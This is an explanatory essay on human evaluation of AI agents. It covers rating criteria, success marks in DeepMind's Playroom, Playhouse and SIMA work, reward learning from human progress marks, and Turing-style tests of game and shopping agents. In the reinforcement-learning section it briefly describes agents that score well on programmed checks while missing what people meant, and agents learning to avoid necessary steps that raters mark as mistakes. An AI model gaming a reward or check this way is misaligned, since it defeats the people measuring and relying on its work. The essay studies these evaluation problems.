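Equal weights do well partly because sums with quite different weights often rank things similarly. Take two criteria $X$ and $Y$ with the same spread and a correlation of $r$. If one organiser uses $X + 2Y$ and another uses $2X + Y$, the correlation between their scores is

$$\frac{4 + 5r}{5 + 4r}.$$

This is 0.80 when the criteria are unrelated (a figure Dawes also gives), 0.93 when $r = 0.5$, and 0.50 when $r = -0.5$. So the choice of weights, like the choice of question, matters most when the criteria conflict. It also matters for particular pairs such as A and B, even if most agents would keep their ranks.

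Recent results from Yang and colleagues also suggest that better weights bring modest gains. They used six collections of paired AI answers, had an AI judge mark each criterion, and checked how often the higher-scoring answer was the preferred one. Their weights raised this rate from 77.1% to 79.5% on one collection, and by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points across all six. Since they chose some settings separately for each collection, the gains may be slightly overstated.

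Dawes's results also require the criteria to have comparable spreads. If raw test scores in the hundreds were added to grades between 3 and 4, the grades would barely affect the total. BASALT rescaled its ratings before averaging them across the four tasks for a similar reason. A higher value on each criterion should also predict a better outcome, whatever the values of the others. Location does not meet this condition if there is no waterfall, though this may not be a serious problem. In the ellipse study, the true values came from multiplying pairs of features and adding the products, but a plain sum still had a correlation of 0.97 with them.

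### What if there is no outcome to predict?

All five rows of Dawes's table have an outcome separate from both the judges and the formula, such as a diagnosis or a student's grades, so Dawes can say which was right. A village house usually has no such outcome. If the overall verdict and the sum of the criteria disagree about which house is better, the disagreement alone can't show whether the verdict or the sum is wrong.

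Dawes thought sums were still useful in such cases, and described how the Denver police chose a new bullet in the 1970s. Policymakers settled on three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones, and the city council accepted the resulting choice. The new bullet stopped people better than the old one and was less likely to injure them, so on those criteria it was an improvement under any sensible weights. However, the choice among the best new bullets depended on the weights. The ratings for injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights effectively gave two thirds of the total to one quality.

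When there is no outcome to compare ratings with, researchers often measure how much raters agree. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, had people at conferences rate talks either once overall or on five separate criteria. Raters who used the criteria agreed more in four of six sessions, and three of these differences were statistically significant. In a second study, with posters, they again agreed more, but the difference was not significant. If the five ratings are combined, agreement should rise somewhat because their random errors partly cancel out. Greater agreement also doesn't show that the ratings are more accurate.

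Researchers can also check ratings against the same person's choices between pairs. *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) did this with ratings of colleges. Combined ratings of separate characteristics matched people's choices better than overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. People preferred giving overall ratings. But choices between pairs are also overall judgments, so matching them better doesn't show that a set of ratings is more correct.

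The education researcher Royce Sadler takes the opposite view from Dawes. He argues that criteria fixed in advance have weak theoretical support and often produce unsound judgments, and that assessors should judge the whole work first and then explain their verdict. If the house task aims to build what people like best after looking at the whole house, a judge's verdict is a direct but noisy sample of what the organisers want to measure, rather than a prediction of a later outcome. A sum that leaves out something people like will then be wrong, even if it is consistent.

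Some open-ended tasks have partial outcomes that could help compare the two methods. The organisers could leave the game running, check whether the animals are still in the pen ten minutes later, and see whether the overall verdicts or the summed answers predicted this better. This would fairly test judgments about whether the pen works, but not judgments about whether it suits the village.

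## How do people mark success or failure in a recorded episode?

Researchers can avoid choosing weights by asking people only whether the player in each episode did what it was told. A success mark is a person's recorded answer, sometimes placed at the moment in the video when the player succeeded or failed. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have used success marks since 2020 to compare agents, first in simulated rooms and later in commercial video games.

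Their tasks are typically to lift a toy or put one object next to another, which are much smaller than building a house that suits its village. But people phrase the instructions however they like, and nobody can write a program that decides in general whether a player followed them.

### Setters and solvers in the Playroom

The work began with *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020), which used the Playroom, a simulated space with toys and furniture in random positions. One player, the setter, gives an instruction or asks a question, and the other, the solver, carries it out or answers. The setter sees a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looks around and types an instruction that fits both the prompt and the room.

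In one episode, a setter typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table", apparently meaning a red toy aeroplane. The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also near the table. The researchers counted this as a success because the keyboard matched the instruction, even if the setter meant something else.

They collected 610,608 of these games between pairs of people and trained agents to imitate the players. Annotators then judged five types of episode:

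| Type of episode | Setter | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Human game | Live person | Live person |
| Solver test | Replay of a recorded person | Agent |
| Setter test | Agent | Motionless stand-in |
| Joint test | Agent | Agent |
| Live test | Live person | Agent |

In a solver test, the replayed setter moves and types exactly as the person did in the recording, whatever the agent does. Researchers can produce thousands of these episodes without human participants, but the two players can't converse or cooperate. The team therefore left out two prompts, including the one that asks the solver to hand something over.

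In a setter test, annotators judged whether the agent's instruction fit the prompt and what the agent had seen so far. An agent that asked for a blue teddy bear without first looking for one failed, even if the room contained one.

### One mark instead of a curve

Annotators watched each episode from the player's point of view and used the mouse to move back and forth in the video. They could draw a curve below the video whose height showed how well the player was doing at each moment. But drawing curves took a long time, and the researchers found it hard to get consistent curves across annotators or kinds of instruction.

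The researchers settled for a yes-or-no decision. An annotator who thought the player had succeeded drew a small spike at the moment of success. The agent's score depended only on whether there was a spike.

The team also shortened the videos. In solver episodes, annotators saw nothing before the instruction and at most 60 seconds in total. If the solver typed an answer, the video stopped five seconds later, because only the first answer counted. These limits made annotation easier, and more than 95% of human episodes fitted within each one. They also determined some judgments in advance, since a solver that miscounted the toys and then corrected itself had to be marked as a failure.

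Annotators marked the best agent as successful in 57% of its solver tests, compared with 20% for an agent that learned by simple imitation and more than 90% for people. When the best agent played both roles, annotators approved of both the instruction and the response in 40% of episodes.

For some episodes, the researchers collected several marks, treated the majority as correct, and counted ties as failures. About 88% to 92% of individual marks on human episodes matched the majority. This overstates how often two annotators would agree, since each annotator's own mark counts toward the majority. The researchers didn't try to separate real differences of opinion, such as whether one object is "near" another, from lapses of attention.

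### Does a live partner make a difference?

People also played as live setters with four of the agents. The best agent succeeded 59% of the time with live setters and 57% with replayed ones, and the agents ranked in much the same order. The two-point gap is larger than the sampling error, and may be because live setters, unlike replayed ones, can step out of the agent's way.

The live setters decided when to end an episode, but other people marked the recordings for success afterwards, using the same software as for the solver tests. The comparison therefore shows that replacing a live setter with a replay makes little difference to the score, but not that an observer's mark matches the opinion of the person who gave the instruction. Only that person knows whether "the object next to the magenta table" meant the aeroplane.

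### The Standardised Test Suite

The team then moved to the Playhouse, a similar environment with several rooms, where live setters did judge the agents they played with. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes the problems with relying on these judgments. Each agent needed about 2,200 five-minute episodes, or more than 180 hours of play, and an episode contained 3.5 instructions on average. Setters also tended to give weaker agents slightly easier instructions, which inflated those agents' success rates relative to the others.

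The Standardised Test Suite puts every agent in the same situations. It works like this:

1. Researchers choose a recorded interaction between two people. In one, the setter asks the solver to "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow".
2. They replay the beginning of the recording. The agent sees everything that the human solver saw, but its body repeats the human's actions.
3. At a chosen moment, such as just after the instruction, the agent takes control.
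4. The agent acts for a fixed time while the computer records what happens. This recording is called a continuation.
5. An annotator watches the video, skipping through it if they like, and places one marker at the first moment of success or failure.
6. The agent's score is the percentage of its continuations that annotators marked as successes.

One agent picked up the pillow and touched the correct candle with it. Another picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. The second agent had evidently understood part of the instruction, but it got the same mark as an agent that stood still.

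If an agent fails and then succeeds, the annotator has to mark the failure. This is stricter than BASALT's questions about the animal pen. Judges could still say that a player had a good pen at the end of the video, even if it had first fenced in the wrong animal and then corrected the mistake.

The first version of the suite had 16 categories of task with ten scenarios each. Every agent played each scenario ten times, which gives

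$$16 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}600$$

continuations per agent. The researchers picked the scenarios from a month of recordings that they hadn't used for training, and relied on their own judgment to include both easy and hard ones in each category.

If the 1,600 results were independent, an agent with a success rate of 70% would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. But continuations of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. In the extreme case, where an agent always or never succeeds in a given scenario, there are only 160 independent results and the standard error is 3.6 points. This larger error matters if the score is meant to predict how the agent would do in new scenarios.

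Evaluating an agent from recorded episodes took less than a sixth of the human time that live evaluation did, because annotators didn't have to think of instructions or wait for the agent to carry them out. With 25% fewer annotators, the team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month.

The savings come with a loss of realism. After the agent takes control, the setter stands still and says nothing, so the suite can't test a real conversation. Researchers also have to be able to restore the environment to its exact state at the handover, which is difficult in many games and usually impossible in the physical world.

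### How accurate are the marks?

The researchers checked the annotators by mixing in reference episodes with known answers. Annotators reached a balanced accuracy of close to 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real successes marked as successes and the share of real failures marked as failures. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when one answer is much more common. In the Playroom, annotators marked 93% of human instruction-following episodes as successes. Someone who marked every episode as a success without watching would have been right 93% of the time, but with a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

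The researchers conclude that annotators' errors add little variance to the scores. But errors can also shift the scores. Suppose annotators recognise a share $a$ of the successes and a share $b$ of the failures. An agent that really succeeds with probability $p$ will then have an expected score of

$$s = a\,p + (1 - b)(1 - p).$$

If both shares are 0.9, this becomes $s = 0.1 + 0.8p$. An agent that always succeeds scores 90%, one that always fails scores 10%, and every gap between agents shrinks by a fifth. Strict annotators with $a = 0.82$ and $b = 0.98$ have the same balanced accuracy, but they would give the agent that always succeeds only 82%. Both cases preserve the agents' order, as long as annotators make the same kinds of errors with all of them.

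Errors in marking single episodes can largely average out when the marks are combined into a success rate for each agent. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes an AI model that learned to predict people's success marks in the Playroom. Its balanced accuracy was only 62% on the best agent's episodes, while people reached about 90% on a wider mix of episodes. Yet the success rates it predicted for different agents accounted for 92% of the variation in the rates that people gave them.

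The team also checked whether the suite ranked agents in the same order as live evaluation. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated:

| Measure | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 |
| Scripted tasks | 0.64 |
| Log probabilities | 0.46 |

In the scripted tasks, a program gives the instruction and checks the result, for example whether the agent has lifted an object above a certain height. Another measure is the log probability that the agent assigns to the actions people took in recordings. It weights every moment equally, including the many when a player does nothing, although success may depend on a single grasp.

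The reported p-values suggest that these correlations cover about 20 agents. With so few agents, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the suite and from 0.3 to 0.8 for the scripted tasks. The suite probably predicts live results better than the scripted tasks do, but the margin is uncertain.

### Why did people score only 73%?

When people played the scenarios themselves, they succeeded about 73% of the time on average, although experts could get close to 100%. To find out why, the researchers reviewed 100 randomly chosen human episodes that annotators had marked as failures:

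| Reason for the failure mark | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The player made no attempt | 25 |
| The player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player had trouble with the controls | 2 |
| The annotator was strict about what counts | 15 |
| The answer was ambiguous | 15 |
| The annotator marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

The researchers trace 59 of these failure marks to the players and 41 to the annotators. If the sample is typical, the annotators account for about 11 of the 27 percentage points that people lost, and more lenient marking would raise the human score to about 84%. This estimate is rough because the review didn't cover episodes marked as successes, some of which may have been failures.

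Another seven points come from people who didn't try. The team's agents had also reached about 73%, but the group they matched included people sitting still, so the result doesn't mean the agents could do everything an attentive person can.

Only 11 of the judgments are clearly wrong. The ambiguous cases were mostly disagreements about colours, such as shades of pink, or about the number of objects when one was hidden. Strict annotators failed solvers for typing something unnecessary in the chat, or rejected a row of objects because a potted plant was lying on its side. The instruction to make a row doesn't specify whether the plants have to stand upright. A written rule would help annotators agree, but whoever wrote it would have to choose between the strict and the lenient reading.

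Strictness can also affect the ranking. If all agents topple plants equally often, a strict annotator lowers all their scores by a similar amount. But an agent that chatters while it works will drop further in score than a silent one, even if both do what the setter asked.

### Marking progress and mistakes

Later in 2022, the same team used more detailed marks to train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and learns to repeat those that lead to reward. A single mark per task is a poor source of reward because it doesn't show which of the agent's many actions helped.

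In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), raters looked through recordings of five-minute episodes and marked moments when the solver made progress towards its goal or moved away from it. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom, picking up the duck and entering the bedroom were positive events. Picking up something else, wandering into another room, saying something irrelevant and knocking over other objects were negative. Raters made about 14 marks per episode and 5.1 million in all. Most episodes had only one rater.

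The Playhouse researchers chose to treat each mark as a comparison between two moments of the same episode, rather than have raters compare whole episodes. BASALT's judges could compare whole episodes because both players had the same task and started in the same spot. In the Playhouse, setters chose their own instructions, so one episode might be about ducks and the next about counting chairs.

They trained a neural network to watch an episode up to time $t$ and output a number $U(t)$, which represents how well things are going. For an earlier moment $t_1$ and a later one $t_2$, the model's probability that a rater prefers the later moment is

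$$P(t_2 \text{ preferred to } t_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(t_2) - U(t_1))}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with two moments in place of two agents. Training pushes $U(t_2)$ above $U(t_1)$ if raters made only positive marks between the two moments, and below it if they made only negative marks. If they made no marks, training keeps the two values close. Training excludes pairs with both kinds of mark in between.

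The agent's reward at each step is the change in this number:

$$r_t = U(t+1) - U(t).$$

Suppose $U$ starts at 0, rises to 2 when the agent picks up the duck, falls to 1 when it enters the wrong room and reaches 4 when the duck is on the shelf. The agent receives rewards of +2, −1 and +3, which add up to 4. It gains nothing overall by repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck, as long as each drop lowers $U$ as much as each pickup raised it. The researchers also tried a model that predicted the raters' marks directly and used those predictions as rewards, but agents trained with it did significantly worse.

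In live tests, setters judged that the agent trained on changes in $U$ succeeded 89% of the time, which is 93% of the human rate. It also finished tasks faster than an agent trained by imitation alone. Another agent, trained with programmed rewards on six scripted tasks, did well on those tasks but poorly when people judged it on new test-suite scenarios. This is good evidence that the programmed checks missed much of what people meant by following an instruction.

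The live figures imply that people succeeded about 96% of the time, compared with 73% in the original test suite. The two tests had different instructions and different judges, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. The same agent can therefore be close to human level on one test and far from it on another.

One weakness of progress marks is that they all count equally, whether the agent knocked over a lamp or brought the wrong object. The researchers also worry that raters judge what is easy to see in the moment. An agent may have to take the books off a shelf before the duck will fit, and a rater who doesn't realise this may mark removing them as a mistake. An agent trained on such marks would learn to avoid necessary steps that look bad.

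### Strict judges in commercial games

DeepMind's SIMA agent, introduced in 2024, follows typed instructions in commercial games such as No Man's Sky, seeing only the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Most of its tasks take less than about ten seconds. For some tasks, a program can detect success by looking for a message that the game displays when the player completes the task. For the others, DeepMind relied on human judges to watch videos of the agent. Each video usually had five judges, all with at least 16 hours of experience in the game.

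These judges were told to be strict. If the agent did something irrelevant first, they had to mark the episode as a failure even if the agent completed the task afterwards. On one set of No Man's Sky tasks, people who knew the game succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 34% for SIMA and 11% for a version of SIMA without access to the instructions. The judges didn't know that some of the players were human.

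Some people seem to have failed because of small detours. For example, a player asked to recharge a mining beam first opened the starship menu. If the player then recharged the beam, most observers would probably say the task was done. The 60% therefore reflects how directly people went about the tasks as well as whether they could do them. Disagreement between judges may also make a perfect score impossible.

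SIMA 2 is the successor to SIMA and builds on Google's Gemini model. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) again collected five independent ratings per video for tasks that no program could easily check. Raters also compared pairs of episodes and chose the one in which the instruction was carried out more successfully. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to the human rate, both on tasks judged by people and on tasks checked by programs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports completion rates of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people.

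The human success rate again depends on the conditions, including time limits and players' experience. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and people often ran out of time because they weren't paying attention at the start or couldn't work the menus fast enough. They did better when the researchers removed the limits. The researchers also tested people on two games that neither they nor SIMA 2 had experience with, Minecraft and the Viking game ASKA. On their first attempts, these people completed about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks, according to automatic checks.

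The SIMA Team warn against reading too much into direct comparisons between agents and people, because they fail in different ways. People more often ran out of time, while agents more often searched in the wrong places, and a success rate of 65% doesn't show which happened.

The team also used human judgments to set up an automatic judge. Gemini scored each video from 0 to 100 under a rubric that covered both completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. The researchers adjusted the rubric until the scores fitted people's choices in a small set of paired episodes. They counted a score of 50 or more as a success, so the pass-or-fail result reflects both criteria.

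### Between a verdict and a rubric

People give each episode a single mark, success or failure, based on whether the player did what the setter instructed. This question is much narrower than "Which player is better overall?" and resembles the direct questions on the BASALT form, such as whether the player created a waterfall. Because the instruction is the only criterion, researchers can test thousands of different instructions without writing a rubric for each one.

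A marker placed at the moment of success also records how long the agent took, so researchers don't have to ask judges which player was faster. But an agent that succeeds only in the easiest scenarios may look quick if researchers count only its successes. The reinforcement-learning study avoided this by plotting the share of all scenarios that each agent had completed after a given time.

Grouping tasks into categories also helps. In the original test suite, an agent without vision did reasonably well at answering questions, presumably because many have only a few likely answers and it could guess, but it failed almost completely at following instructions. The overall success rate counts lucky guesses as successes, and the researchers left a correction for later work.

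Success rates by category show which kinds of task an agent fails at, but they don't break down a single performance as BASALT's criteria do. A low success rate at arranging objects, for example, doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the instructions, couldn't find the objects or kept dropping them. To find out, its builders have to watch the videos or ask annotators more questions.

A plain success mark also leaves out how the player did the task. An agent that walks straight to the duck and one that bumps into every chair on the way can both succeed. The SIMA judges' strict instructions made the mark reflect some of this difference, but they also made failures harder to interpret, since a failed agent may have been unable to do the task or may only have done it indirectly. Asking separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything irrelevant first would distinguish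 these cases, probably with little extra work.

An annotator who marks only success may also ignore side effects, or may fail the agent for them without recording why. Raters in the reinforcement-learning study were told to mark knocked-over objects as negative, while BASALT's form had a separate question about harm to the village.

The most serious omission for difficult tasks is partial progress. When the best Playroom agent failed, it often did something close to what the setter had asked, but close attempts earned nothing. If an agent almost always fails, its marks are nearly all the same and contain very little information. With a success probability of $p$, a mark carries at most

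$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1 - p) \log_2 (1 - p)$$

bits of information about what the agent did. This is 1 bit when the agent succeeds half the time but only about 0.01 bits when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. This is also why Ryu and colleagues' pass-or-fail results for the BASALT house can't rank the agents below GoUp, which all scored 0%.

Longer tasks will make it harder to rely on one mark per episode. Google DeepMind (2026) is working with the makers of EVE Online, a space game with a persistent world, on problems that include planning over weeks, months or years. Annotators cannot watch a year of play to mark the moment of success. They could judge short stretches instead, but they might miss the long-term value of a move that looks like a setback.

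## Is acting like a human the same as doing the task well?

A success mark shows whether a player did a task, but not whether the player behaved like a person while doing it. The BASALT form asked about this separately: "Which player seemed more human-like (rather than a bot or computer player)?" This question is easy to confuse with two others, which player is actually human and which did the task better. The answers can differ for the same pair of recordings, and guessing looks different on each:

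| Question | Is there a correct answer? | If judges can't tell the players apart |
|---|---|---|
| Which player seems more human-like? | No | Choices split about evenly |
| Which player is the human? | Yes, if exactly one of them is | About half the answers are right |
| Which player did the task better? | Not for an open-ended task | Draws, or choices that split about evenly |

Asking which player is human is a form of Turing test. In the original test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the video versions, judges only watch. Their accuracy is 100% if they always recognise the human and about 50% if they guess. An accuracy near 0% would mean they can reliably tell the players apart but mistake the agent for the human.

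### The Navigation Turing Test

*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can recognise human play in a big-budget video game. The player runs across a large map to a marked location. A program can time the run, so the researchers could check that their agents were good at the task before asking anyone whether the agents looked human.

They trained two agents by trial and error, rewarding them for approaching the goal and penalising every step. The symbolic agent received only numbers, such as its position and the distance to the goal. The hybrid agent also received a coarse image showing how far away its surroundings were. Both learned to reach the goal reliably.

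Sixty employees each watched ten pairs of videos and answered, for each pair, "Which video is more likely to be human?" Six of the pairs showed a person and an agent. On these pairs, the 30 employees who saw the hybrid agent were right 84% of the time, and the 30 who saw the symbolic agent 77%. The majority picked the human in every one of these pairs.

The other four pairs compared the two agents with each other, so they had no correct answer and show only which agent seemed more human-like. Judges chose the hybrid agent 78% of the time in the first group and 62% in the second. This is odd, because judges had found the hybrid agent slightly easier to tell from a person, with 84% accuracy against 77% for the symbolic agent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those accuracies imply that the symbolic agent should win about 61% of its comparisons with the hybrid agent, but it lost in both groups.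 This could be chance, since the two groups had different judges and only six human-agent pairs each. It could also mean that a single number can't describe how human an agent seems.

The difference between 78% and 62% also shows that each group judged more favorably the agent it had seen in all ten pairs. Devlin and colleagues matched the videos across the groups and suggest that what judges had already watched may have influenced their judgments.

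They also trained AI models to distinguish recordings of people from recordings of agents. The best models were right 85% of the time, but all of them were poor at predicting which of the two agents people would find more human-like.

### An agent that passed

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, looked at how the two agents moved and noticed that they swung the camera wildly, often hit walls and sometimes moved too slowly. (Stephanie Milani also led the work on the BASALT dataset.) They trained a third agent with a penalty for each of these faults and let it turn by smaller angles. They call it the reward-shaping agent. Workers on Mechanical Turk then compared each agent with human players, six pairs per worker:

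| Study | Agent | Judges | Judgments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Symbolic | 30 | 180 | 77% (mean) |
| 2021 | Hybrid | 30 | 180 | 84% (mean) |
| 2023 | Symbolic | 50 | 300 | 83% (median) |
| 2023 | Hybrid | 50 | 300 | 83% (median) |
| 2023 | Reward-shaping | 92 | 552 | 50% (median) |

An agent passed if the 95% confidence interval for the median judge's accuracy included 50%. Only the reward-shaping agent passed. By this rule, an agent that judges consistently mistook for the human would fail, because they could still tell the two apart even though they labeled them incorrectly.

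The test is also not very sensitive. Each judge saw six pairs, so the median score can only move in coarse steps. If every judge had the same chance of being right on each pair, the median would most likely be three out of six as long as that chance was between about 42% and 58%. Passing therefore shows only that the agent was hard to recognise. The share of correct answers among all 552 answers would be a better measure.

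The judges also answered a different question from the one in 2021: "Which video navigates more like a human would in the real world?" The researchers counted an answer as right if the judge picked the human recording. But people do things in games that they wouldn't do in real life, such as jumping from a great height, so a judge could pick the agent's video without believing that a human made it. The wording can't explain the whole result, because judges were right far more often about the other two agents when asked the same question.

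By the end of training, all three agents took about 12 seconds on average to reach the goal. Ranking them by time alone would have produced a tie, although judges could easily tell two of them from a person. Judges' confidence did not reflect their accuracy, since they were exactly as certain about the reward-shaping agent as about the symbolic one but much less accurate.

### What judges look for

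The judges explained each choice in writing. Zuniga, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation*, had already studied hundreds of judgments of an agent that passed a Turing test, and their work supplied the first list of categories for the 2023 study. Two researchers then sorted 395 explanations by the signs that judges mentioned:

- Smoothness: whether the player and camera moved steadily or in jerks and zigzags.
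- Purpose: whether the player seemed to know where it was going.
- Response to surroundings: whether it stayed on paths, explored or collected useful items.
- Collisions: whether it avoided obstacles.
- Intuition: a feeling that the judge couldn't explain.
- Self-reference: whether the player moved as the judge would.

Judges cited smoothness more than any other sign. It made up about 40% of the signs they used to describe human-like behaviour and 49% of those they used to describe behaviour that was not human-like. They mostly associated people with smooth, purposeful movement that responds to the surroundings. Such movement is also a sign of a good player, which is one reason human-likeness and competence are hard to separate.

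But judges can read the same behavior as a sign of either a human or a machine. Some judges said that running into objects suggested a machine, while another thought that a player who briefly hit a wall and readjusted was a person who had looked away. One judge chose the player with the more direct path, which was the agent, because "a human generally would take the easiest route".

BASALT judges disagreed in the same way about players who stood still. The judge in the pen example considered doing nothing bot-like. But Milani and colleagues also quote another judge, who wrote that an idle player "went AFK", gamers' shorthand for a person who has left the keyboard.

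### Clumsy people

The symbolic and hybrid agents were good at their task but still looked like machines. People can also do a task badly. The BASALT organisers released nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the four tasks, and in a few of them the players did very badly. One fell into a ravine and died within five seconds. Another finished a waterfall and then stared at it for three minutes until time ran out instead of pressing Escape, and a judge might well have mistaken that player for a frozen agent. In 67 recordings of FindCave, the player found a cave but explored it, left and went looking for others.

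In the 2012 BotPrize, a contest for bots in the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004, judges rated the two winning bots as more human than the average human player. Players carried an extra gun for tagging opponents as human or bot, and a player's humanness rating was the share of tags that called it human. The winning bots had ratings of 52%, while the human players averaged 40%, according to UT News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012).

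Gizmodo's *How Did This Game Bot Score Higher Than Humans* objects that real people should have scored 100%. That is too strict, since a few seconds of a gunfight may not contain enough evidence to tell whether a player is human. But the article is right that a bot can't be more human than a human. The ratings measure how well players matched the judges' idea of a person, and the bots matched it better than the human players did.

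Judges tagged opponents one at a time instead of making a forced choice between two videos, so guessing would not necessarily produce a score of 50%. If judges guessed and said "human" 40% of the time, every player would score about 40%. The human players' rating is therefore a better standard of comparison than 50%.

One of the winners, MirrorBot, imitated the players it met. Its creator, Mihai Polceanu, argues in *MirrorBot* that this made it seem more human. Copying an opponent's movements can suggest that a player is paying attention, which judges may associate with people even if it doesn't help the player win.

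The BotPrize judges were also playing the game. *Assessing Believability* (Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues) argues that taking part can distort both the play and the judgments, and that outside observers are often fairer. The Mario AI Championship, a series of contests based on a copy of Super Mario Bros., used outside observers with no special expertise. *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012* (Togelius, Shaker and colleagues, 2013) explains that the contest had separate tracks for playing well and for playing like a person, so an entrant could win one without doing well in the other. *The Turing Test Track of the 2012 Mario AI Championship* (Shaker, Togelius and colleagues, 2013) describes entries to the second track that set out to imitate human playing style.

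### Human-like compared with whom?

The BASALT question contrasts a human-like player with a bot but doesn't specify what kind of human. Milani and colleagues themselves ask whether the standard should be a novice or an expert Minecraft player, and whether the agent should behave as if a person were controlling it or as if it were a person living in that world.

Suppose one video shows a player building a house quickly with no wasted movement, and another shows a player who keeps opening the wrong menu and misplacing blocks. Two judges may agree completely about what happened in the videos but disagree about which player is more human-like. A judge who imagines an expert will probably choose the first, and a judge who imagines a beginner will choose the second.

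Judges in the 2023 navigation study had instructions to assume that the human was a competent player who knew the map, which partly settled the matter. This assumption makes the answers easier to interpret, but it makes competence part of the definition of human-likeness. A judge who follows the instructions has to count wandering against a player, even though real people wander.

The instruction was unclear about whether judges should imagine a person in the real world or a person at a keyboard. Sidestepping while facing forward, for example, is common in games but a strange way to walk down a street. Of the 53 explanations the researchers checked, 11 clearly referred to how people play games, 2 clearly referred to how people move in real life, and 40 were unclear. Milani, Juliani and colleagues suspect that earlier questions about gaming experience made judges think of game players. They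 recommend asking about both interpretations side by side, so that judges notice the difference.

### What judges expect from a bot

To decide whether a player is human, judges also need an idea of what bots do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of human recordings look smooth but only 20% of bot recordings do. If humans and bots are equally common, the chance that a smooth player is human is

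$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.2} = 75\%.$$

If bots improve until 90% of their recordings look smooth, the chance that a smooth recording came from a person falls to $0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 40\%$. Smoothness then suggests a bot, even though people play exactly as before.

The 2023 judges seem to have disagreed about whether smooth movement looks human. Those who identified the human in more than 80% of their pairs more often described it as human, while less accurate judges more often called it a sign of a machine. The researchers think the less accurate judges expected AI to move more perfectly than people. However, the accuracy figures imply that most of these judges had watched the reward-shaping agent and most of the accurate ones had watched the hybrid, so the two groups may also have been describing different behaviour. Experience with games did not predict accuracy for any of the agents.

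Judges' expectations are a problem for anyone who adds new agents to an old set of comparisons, as the BASALT organisers encourage. A judge who called a player human-like in 2022 was comparing it with the bots of the time. Judges who have since seen much better agents may judge the same two recordings differently. To check, researchers could show some of the old pairs to new judges before combining the old and new answers into one rating.

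### Which shopper is the machine?

More recently, *USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI simulators that imitate online shoppers as they scroll through products, open pages and put things in the cart. Shops could use such simulators to test a new way of recommending products before showing it to customers.

Annotators saw two records of a shopping session, one real and one simulated, each showing the shopper's steps and screens. They chose the one they thought a machine had made or answered "Unsure". Three annotators judged each pair, with 200 pairs for each of four simulators. For the best simulator, OPTD, 38.7% of answers were right, 26.3% were wrong and 35% were "Unsure".

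OPTD was hard to recognise, but annotators probably did better than guessing. Their 38.7% accuracy should not be compared with 50%, because they could decline to answer. Guessing would produce about as many right answers as wrong ones, whereas just under 60% of their definite answers were right. The lead of right over wrong answers is nearly four times its standard error if all 600 answers were independent, and still about twice if the three annotators always agreed.

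The "Unsure" answers also make it harder to compare simulators. Annotators were unsure about another simulator, Customer-R1, in 47% of cases, more often than for OPTD, but they usually recognised it when they gave a definite answer. OPTD had the lowest share of right answers of the four, at 38.7%, so at least that share of the answers about Customer-R1 were right, which is at least 73% of the definite ones.

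Zhao and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.528. This statistic measures agreement beyond chance, and is 1 when annotators always agree. A value of 0.528 shows that the annotators responded to similar signs, but they could still have agreed on a wrong answer.

A simulated shopper is meant to act like a real customer, not to shop well. Real customers may scroll past the best bargain or leave without buying anything, so a simulator that always found the bargain would be worse. The researchers also tested realism without judges, by checking whether simulated shoppers reacted to a change in product ranking as real customers had. OPTD, which uses a small model trained on shopping records, reproduced 71% of the change in how often people clicked. GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, two OpenAI models with greater general ability, were no more realistic on this test, overshooting the change at 158%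 and 215%.

### When human-likeness is the goal

For a simulated customer, acting like a person is the whole task. It is also a goal for many game characters, because players enjoy a game more when its characters are believable. But different uses require different kinds of human-likeness. Milani, Juliani and colleagues point out that a character meant to make the game world convincing should move as people do in real life. An agent that tests a new game before release should instead move as players do, including the sidestepping. An agent that takes over for a few seconds when a player's connection drops should also play this way, and ideally match that particular player.

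The BASALT instructions don't ask the agent to act like a person, so in the main contest human-likeness matters only as a sign that the agent did the task well. It was a fairly good sign in 2022, when the human experts were far better than any agent. A player that walked around the village looking at the houses before building probably understood the task better than one that placed blocks at random.

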